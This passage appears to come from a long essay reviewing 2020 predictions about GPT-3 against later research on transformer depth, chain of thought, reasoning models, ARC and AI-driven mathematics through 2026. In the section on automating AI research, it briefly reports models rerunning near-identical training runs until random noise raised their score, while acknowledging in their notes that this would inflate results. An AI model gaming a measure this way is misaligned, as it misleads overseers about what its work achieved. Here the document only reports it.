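An input that fills GPT-3's 2,048-token context window needs 49 layers, and the model's 96 layers are enough for more than three million tokens. So on tasks like this, the fixed number of layers would hardly have limited GPT-3 if training had found the shortcut.

To test whether Transformers learn such a solution, the researchers trained them on 100 million sequences of a closely related task, tracking rearrangements of five objects. The longest sequence that a model could follow with 95% accuracy grew quickly with depth. According to the fitted curve, 6 layers could handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Each doubling of the length took 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the formula.

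Adding width helped far less than adding depth, since doubling the width of a 6-layer model let it handle only about seven more rearrangements. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width in the hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer one. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the balance of width and depth hardly affects average loss, but it strongly affects performance on this task. These models were trained only on this task, though, and a model trained on ordinary text might never learn to combine swaps in pairs.

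The shortcut also does not work for every problem. Finding the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, for example, apparently requires working through its gates more or less in order. Merrill and Sabharwal note that adding layers at this slow rate would not be enough for such problems, again assuming standard conjectures hold.

### Why writing down steps helps

All these limits apply to a single pass. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that a model can carry a result from the last layer back to the first by writing it down. In the swap task, the model can write out the row of balls after each swap. Each step then requires only the latest row and the next swap, and the same layers can repeat this as many times as needed.

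In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved how much writing out the working can help a Transformer with two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used remainders after division by a fixed prime, so that every number could be a single token. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to answer directly at every length, even if the width grows as any power of the input length. But a Transformer of constant width that writes out its working can solve problems of any length, with 5 layers for arithmetic and 4 for equations. Its "effective depth", as the paper calls it, grows with the length of the working.

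They also trained small models on these tasks and two others. Accuracy was mostly below 60% without written steps, but models that used them learned the tasks and also did well on problems longer than those they had trained on.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how much a Transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how many it can write. The table combines the paper's results with later ones.

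| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | Problems a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Also every task with a fixed number of states, including the five balls |
| Up to some fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also shows that a Transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ steps. So a fixed number of layers does not limit what a model can compute in principle, as long as it can write out its intermediate results.

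These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and some use slightly idealised versions of attention. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) returns to the task of swapping five objects and warns that models trained in the standard way can have trouble picking out the few tokens that matter. Writing tokens also takes a lot of computation, because each one requires another pass through the whole model.

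A model can also get extra depth by repeating some of its layers, without writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a model can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, using one repetition per step. Tracking the five balls needs only about $\log n$ repetitions, but more than that many written tokens.

### From scratchpads to chains of thought

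People found that written steps helped before anyone had proved why. In 2020 the evidence was anecdotal, such as the report from a commenter on Byrnes's essay. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea systematically.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters to add numbers with up to eight digits. Some models had to give the sum at once, while others first wrote out the steps of the schoolbook method, digit by digit with the carries, in a section of text called a scratchpad. Beyond a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add, while those without failed even at the largest size. Only the models with scratchpads had any success on nine- and ten-digit numbers, which none of the models had been trained on.

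The gains were smaller on harder tasks. A model with 137 billion parameters, given a few examples in its prompt, evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. When the team fine-tuned models on only 374 problems to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad lowered accuracy from 10% to 5%. With more training examples, the scratchpad improved accuracy instead.

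Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that large models could write useful reasoning steps without fine-tuning. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning in ordinary sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The GPT-3 models are later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

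| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Writing out reasoning steps made the small models worse, because their steps were fluent but illogical. It tripled the largest model's score. The benefit of written steps therefore depended on scale, and testing only direct answers would have greatly underestimated what the larger models could do.

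Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra passes were enough on their own. They had the largest LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning. It scored 6.4%, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it used a chain of thought. The theory explains this well, because the dots are the same for every problem and so carry no results from the last layer back to the first. They let the model do more work in parallel, which is like adding width.

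Longer chains were less reliable. After seeing examples with two-word names, PaLM correctly joined the last letters of two words 99% of the time, three words 95% of the time, and four words 63% of the time.

### Training models to reason at length

Wei and colleagues had used examples to show models how to reason. OpenAI went further with o1, released in September 2024, by using reinforcement learning to train the model to produce long chains of thought. OpenAI published few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

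DeepSeek began with a pretrained model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but nothing for the quality of the reasoning. The training algorithm then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

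$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training made responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses were correct and all had the right format, each correct one would get an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 failed in the same way, the model would learn nothing from them, so the method depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

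The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its responses grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". It also mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used some human-style examples to train R1, a version with more readable responses. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes it as about level with o1 on many tests of reasoning and mathematics.

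*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that response length and scores also rose together when another team repeated this kind of training on a different model. That alone does not show that length caused the improvement, since training changes other things too. R1-Zero provides better evidence, because both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training.

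The most direct test is to vary the thinking time of a trained model. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports results for two models on the same AIME problems under three length limits.

| Average tokens written | Accuracy with 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| About 950 | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| About 1,600 | 27.9% | 31.6% |
| About 2,550 | 40.4% | 47.6% |

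Accuracy more than tripled when a model wrote 2.7 times as much, but a model with nearly five times as many parameters scored only a few points higher. The table probably overstates the benefit of longer output, because a short limit can cut a model off before it finishes. Another model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to keep to a length limit, scored 29% with only 833 tokens.

### Imitation and the Tower of Hanoi

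Some critics doubt that written steps amount to reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that writing out steps leads a model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, and predicts that the model will do badly on unfamiliar problems. Imitation probably explains much of what Wei and colleagues observed, since their prompts supplied the pattern to follow. It explains R1-Zero's progress less well. That model's pretraining text surely contained many worked solutions, but its later training rewarded correct answers whether or not the reasoning looked human.

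The best-known criticism came from researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves. The models handled small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with 8 disks and none with 9.

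*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test measured whether models could write out very long lists. With 15 disks, a full solution has 32,767 moves. When asked for a short program that would print the moves, several leading models nearly always gave a correct one. This shows that they could produce the procedure, though the program is a textbook exercise and could have been memorized from training data.

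As in janus's example of a long task, a small error rate per move is enough to explain the sudden collapse on this puzzle. Eight disks take 255 moves, so we would expect R1's 18.2% success rate if it got each move right 99.3% of the time. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve the 9-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, only about 3% of the time. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model without reasoning training making this sort of mistake. It played 22 correct moves with 7 disks, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3.

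The Apple researchers replied that random errors were not the main cause. When they made R1 always choose its most probable token, it failed even earlier, at 8 disks. But this setting removes only randomness, and a model's most probable move can still be wrong.

The stronger evidence in *The Illusion of Thinking* is that R1 also failed on puzzles with short solutions. One of these, in which three pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, takes only 11 moves. Some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, but that cannot explain a failure with three pairs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require searching through many possibilities. That defends the models' record on the Tower of Hanoi, but it also suggests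 that the models of early 2025 were poor at search, as Byrnes and nostalgebraist had expected, even with no limit on the number of steps they could write.

The models did not always use their freedom to write more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes in its summary of Apple's results that they wrote much less once a puzzle was too hard for them to solve. Too few layers cannot fully explain this, because each extra token would have given them another pass through those layers.

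## Can language models form ideas that are not in their training data?

Byrnes's other main doubt was whether a GPT could learn a concept such as quantum capacitance from one good explanation in its training text. He was more sceptical that it could invent such a concept.

### Using a new concept

The GPT-3 paper includes a test with six made-up words. Brown and colleagues wrote the example sentence for the first word, and GPT-3 used the other five correctly. Five trials are too few to show reliability, because a model that succeeds only 55% of the time would get all five right in about one in 20 such tests. The words were also easy. "Farduddle" is only a new name for a familiar action, while understanding quantum capacitance requires combining several ideas from physics.

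Garrett Tanzer and colleagues set a harder test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They chose Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They put material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences in the prompt, then asked for translations. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But when Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar, they found that nearly all the benefit came from the sentences. The model had learned something new from its prompt, but mostly from examples rather than from explanations, which were what Byrnes had asked about.

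Models use facts less flexibly when they learn them through training than when they read them in the prompt. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had composed a particular piece of music. The models could say what the person had composed, but when asked who had composed the piece, they gave the right name no more probability than a random one. A model can easily answer that question when the same sentence is in its prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on the same material and also found that models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Fine-tuned models generalised better when the training text included inferences that a model had already drawn from the facts.

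This fits the distinction Byrnes made in 2020 between responding to an idea in a prompt and learning it permanently.

### Why a conversation leaves no trace

A prompt changes only a model's vectors, not its parameters, so whatever the model works out in a conversation is lost at the end unless someone saves the text. Chatbots that "remember" their users generally save notes and add them to later prompts.

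A developer could instead train the model on each day's conversations. But the same parameters hold everything the model knows, so adjusting them to fit new text disturbs what it learned before. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes how an assistant trained on a company's internal documents gains the knowledge but loses some of its earlier behaviour. Lu then has the retrained model write answers, which an older version scores token by token, and uses those scores to train the new model to respond more like the older one. This restores the lost behaviour, and Lu proposes the method as a tool for continual learning.

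Training a model on new documents is still some way from how a person learns. Somebody has to choose the documents, run the training and repair the damage it does to the model, whereas a student learns from a lecture just by understanding it. In 2026 developers mostly relied on saved notes, very long prompts and periodic retraining.

### Learning from little

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate by the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a similar number of words. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 times as many. Chinchilla was trained on about 10,000 times as many words as a child hears.

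The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and does. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Yet children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so vision can't account for the whole difference. Evolution may account for part of it.

This kind of inefficiency matters a great deal for a new idea, which may have only one page written about it, but little for subjects on which people have already written millions of pages.

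François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to find the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle might require filling in every enclosed shape, and another might require completing a damaged symmetrical pattern. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones should be of little use.

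The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has replaced it twice with harder versions.

| Version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, preview version (December 2024) | 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, released version (2025) | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 85% |
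| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at its launch (March 2026) | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 13%, or 38% with its earlier reasoning kept |

Over four years, larger models raised the score on the original puzzles from 0 to 5%, and then o3, a model trained to reason at length, nearly solved them. Its efficiency is harder to judge from this result, because OpenAI had trained the tested version on most of the public practice puzzles, and at the higher setting it wrote an enormous amount of text for each one. Its score fell to 3% on the second version of the puzzles, which suggests that its skill was narrower than the first score implied, though models caught up in only about another year.

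ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains the two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When the reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted, the score nearly tripled to 38%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much, with the same parameters. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning and actions, which is an easier problem to fix, although 38% is still far below people's performance.

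### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes's harder demand was that models invent new ideas. Mathematical work in 2026 gave far better evidence on whether they can than anyone had in 2020. Problems that have been open for decades are a good test because their solutions are not in the training data and a proof can be checked.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, a point has 16 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives every point in the interior 16 partners. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, but the number of ways grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially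 better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs would never exceed $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ was large enough.

The model found arrangements that exceed it. The Decoder reports that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin estimates the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014. The true maximum is still unknown.

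Its method came from a different branch of mathematics. Counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares is the same as factoring it among the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole. The model replaced these with much larger number systems, using a class field tower, a sequence of number systems each built on the one before. In these systems, the number of suitable directions grows fast enough to raise the exponent. Such towers date from the 1960s, and works cited in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) had already used them to construct codes, but applying them to points on a plane was new. Noga Alon, whom OpenAI quotes, called the answer surprising and the use of the tools "elegant and clever".

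Even if the model only combined existing ideas, Byrnes described a person learning quantum capacitance in the same way, as snapping together pieces they already have. A test that excluded such combinations would also exclude most human inventions.

By July, Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In three dimensions, the conjecture is about maps that send a point $(x, y, z)$ to three polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$. It was that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

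The origin of the idea is harder to establish. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous mathematician on the social network Mathstodon, posted a statement by an author of an unfinished manuscript that had been online since January 2025 without that author's knowledge. The author believed that AI models had since been trained on it, and a student had used AI to trace how it related to a seven-page AI paper on the Jacobian problem. That relation does not show that a model drew on the manuscript. Still, even when a published theorem was clearly not in the training data, it is very hard to establish that none of the ideas behind it were.

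Similar doubts surround the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and said its agents had needed 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told Live Science that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result with no outside force, also with much help from AI.

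A release by OpenAI on 6 October was less open to this kind of doubt because of its size. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had given its agents about 4,000 open problems, and they had solved at least 372, with an average of about three hours of reasoning per solution. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the solutions took a single prompt. OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether those problems needed a different kind of idea.

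### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the next day that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

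Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One route, due to Sergei Stepanov, limits how many points a curve can have. Suppose there are $N$ of them. One constructs a function of degree $D$ that is zero at every point, and zero in a strong sense, with multiplicity $m$ (as $x^m$ is at $x = 0$). A function of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros counted this way, so

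$$mN \le D$$

and a large $m$ keeps $N$ small. The trouble is that multiplicity belongs to things one can differentiate, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a substitute: a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another on a different space. Each link in the proof's chain replaces one degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ links to deal with the primes up to $X$, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

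Alpöge and Claude share the credit. Alpöge wrote that he set the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from a result in OpenAI's October release to 16 November, so he and Claude built on a new idea within six weeks.

That is strong evidence against Byrnes's guess that a prompt could take a GPT no more than a couple of steps beyond the ideas common in its training text. He thought an invention might need 500 insights, many resting on earlier ones. A proof this long must contain many steps that build on previous steps, even if Alpöge is right that much of the code will turn out to be unnecessary. But Byrnes was writing about models trained only to predict text, while Claude was also trained with reinforcement learning and had a proof checker and an expert collaborator.

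Tao had said in March that problems like the Riemann hypothesis are prized partly because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to judge yet how much new mathematics it contains. Mathematicians can now start to study it, but there is no readable version, and Alpöge has explained that his figure of 250,000 pages for one was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage compares the discovery to taking a book off the shelf of a library that contains every possible book.

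Even so, it was one of many successes. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples like those in the Erdős and Jacobian cases made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which suggests that AI's strength is not mainly in finding counterexamples.

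### Inventing methods for AI research

Models did much worse when researchers asked them to improve AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on SDPO, a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

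Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO had brought, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. That method seems to have come from earlier work Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their notes that this would inflate the results.

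*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even more freedom. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers graded the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering without help. But it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested its ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out the flaws, it added caveats and carried on.

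Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

### Novelty or checking?

The details of these experiments do not support the conclusion that the models can prove things but can't have ideas. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent proposed research directions close to those the human authors had taken, and went wrong when it had to test them. In Epoch AI's experiment, models that already knew about SDPO still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after a few bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper. An inability to form new ideas can't explain why a model fails to carry out an idea it has been given.

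The ease of checking results explains more. In Lean, a wrong step fails at once, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep only what works. Epoch AI's test also had a score, but each measurement required a training run and included random noise, which the models learned to exploit. Research papers have no automatic score. Models do well in AI research when there is a fixed measure that takes little compute. For example, ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) reports that an agent trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own trained version.

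But a good measure of success does not guarantee new ideas. Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model, with a clear score and no internet access. The agents made real progress, but every part of the best runs resembled something already in the literature.

The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it tried in October. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues set three problems between them, and a model with that success rate would fail all three about three times in four. OpenAI and Anthropic also used unreleased models for much of the mathematics. Performance on AI research has also improved. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

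Byrnes's test depends on whether a concept is worth having, which no proof checker can judge. Lean can confirm that a chain of theta lifts leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but not that anyone will find the idea useful elsewhere. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners similarly complained in September that laboratories which treat open problems as a benchmark may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. The Erdős result, however, has already led to further work. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* simplifies the model's argument and extends it to more general cases.

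## What researchers expected in 2020 and what happened

Most of the 2020 debate was about what larger models could do in principle, but some people also wrote down what they expected to happen, a few with numbers and dates. The record since then shows who was right, and in some cases whether they were right for the reasons they gave.

Brown and colleagues were more cautious than many of their readers. In the GPT-3 paper's section on limitations, they warned that scaling up any model of this kind might run into the limits of text prediction, and that GPT-3 might already have done so. They noted that training gives every token equal weight, regardless of importance, and gives the model no experience of video or the physical world. They also argued that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict. They thought developers would probably have to add something to prediction, and suggested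 learning goals from people, reinforcement learning and images. Developers have since added all three, but it is harder to say whether they had to, because nobody has published a comparison with an equally expensive model trained only to predict text.

Other remarks from that summer were too vague to check against later results. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked on Twitter that, extrapolating from GPT-3's progress, the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. In Douglas Adams's novel the answer is 42, and 4.398 trillion is $2^{42}$, about 25 times GPT-3's size. In July, Altman called the hype "way too much" and said that GPT-3 still made silly mistakes and was only an early glimpse of what AI would do.

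Andy Jones made a firmer prediction the same month in *Are we in an AI overhang?* An overhang here is a period when companies could already build a far more powerful system but haven't realised it. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing, while the largest technology companies each spent tens of billions of dollars a year on research and equipment. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger within months. He was right that companies had the money and would spend it, but wrong about how quickly. Google's PaLM, published almost two years later, used only about eight times as much computing as GPT-3.

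On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised the discussion without naming the speakers. One participant compared the steady gains from scale to a law of physics, and several expected them to continue far beyond GPT-3. Most participants also expected models trained on images and sound to become common, as they have.

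The participants disagreed about whether such a model understands language. Some thought that a model does not understand language if it is mostly right but fails on rare, important cases. One suggested that a model trained on enough text would encounter natural experiments and could learn cause and effect from them, as economists do. Others thought that whether a model understands language hardly mattered for its performance, since a man who spoke no French had won the French Scrabble championship. One participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and the first system for which it wasn't stupid to ask whether it was AGI. Tamkin and colleagues listed as an open question whether scale alone would bring causal reasoning and common sense. Even specialists who were confident that the trends would continue had not agreed on what abilities would follow.

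### Extending the benchmark curves

Many readers of the GPT-3 paper imagined extending its graphs to larger models. Lukas Finnveden did the calculation, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020).

He began by putting 11 kinds of task on a common scale. If $a$ is a model's accuracy, $r$ the accuracy from guessing and $m$ the highest achievable, its adjusted score is

$$s = \frac{a-r}{m-r}$$

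On a test with four options, for example, an accuracy of 70% gives a score of 0.6 if a perfect result is possible.

He then plotted these scores against loss instead of model size. All eight GPT-3 models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the scaling laws of the time was more than enough for the small models and barely enough for the largest. A plot against size would therefore have understated how much a larger model improves when its training data also grows.

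For most tasks he fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve. He thought the line would probably predict scores above 90% too early, and that the S-curve was more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it. He then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate how much computation each level of loss would take. At 2020 prices, $1 billion bought about $2.4\times10^{26}$ operations, or 760 times what GPT-3 had used.

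Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times as much computing. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times as much was enough, thought 10,000 times might be, and considered success more likely than not at 100,000 to a million times. That last range would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, but he expected better methods and cheaper hardware to cut the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

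GPT-4, released in March 2023, provides a rough check of Finnveden's forecast. OpenAI did not publish how much computing GPT-4 used, but outside estimates are somewhat below 100 times GPT-3's. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, GPT-3 scored 79.3% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about as well as people do. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, the score rose from 36.5 to 80.9, still well short of people's. Some tests had therefore reached their ceiling with less computing than Finnveden expected, and others had not.

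Finnveden's reasoning has held up less well than his curves. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the formulas he had used to convert loss into computing, and developers who followed the correction got more from the same amount of computing. He had allowed for such gains, writing that he would not be surprised if methods became 10 or 100 times more efficient within five years.

He expected a model with near-perfect benchmark scores to be easy to adapt for customer service, routine assistance and simple programming, but probably not to automate most of the economy. He thought no score on these tests would be strong evidence of whether a model could make long-term plans or have new scientific ideas. He added that "some simple variation" on a scaled-up language model might be very capable. Models that reason at length fit that description fairly well, though his curves gave no way to predict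 when they would appear.

### The brain as a yardstick

The most influential forecast of the period estimated how much computing transformative AI would need, meaning AI with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set it out in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Its central formula is

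$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. Cotra put $F$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, about $3\times10^{14}$, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, where $K$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

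Her largest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, $H$, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change has made a model better or worse. GPT-3 gets feedback after every token, so its horizon is a fraction of a second. A model that had to learn how to master a new profession might need months or years of experience for a single example.

Cotra considered three ranges of horizon and three other ways of using biology as a guide. The table gives the typical computation for each, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), and the probabilities from Cotra's report.

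| What sets the requirement | Operations, with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
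| All the computation by animals' nervous systems during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

GPT-3 had used about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, so the most likely row is a hundred billion times higher. To turn this into a date, Cotra projected how fast computing would get cheaper, spending would grow and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She estimated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and gave 2050 as her median.

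In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared these projections with what had happened by February 2026. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 200%. With all the factors combined, effective computing had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had projected.

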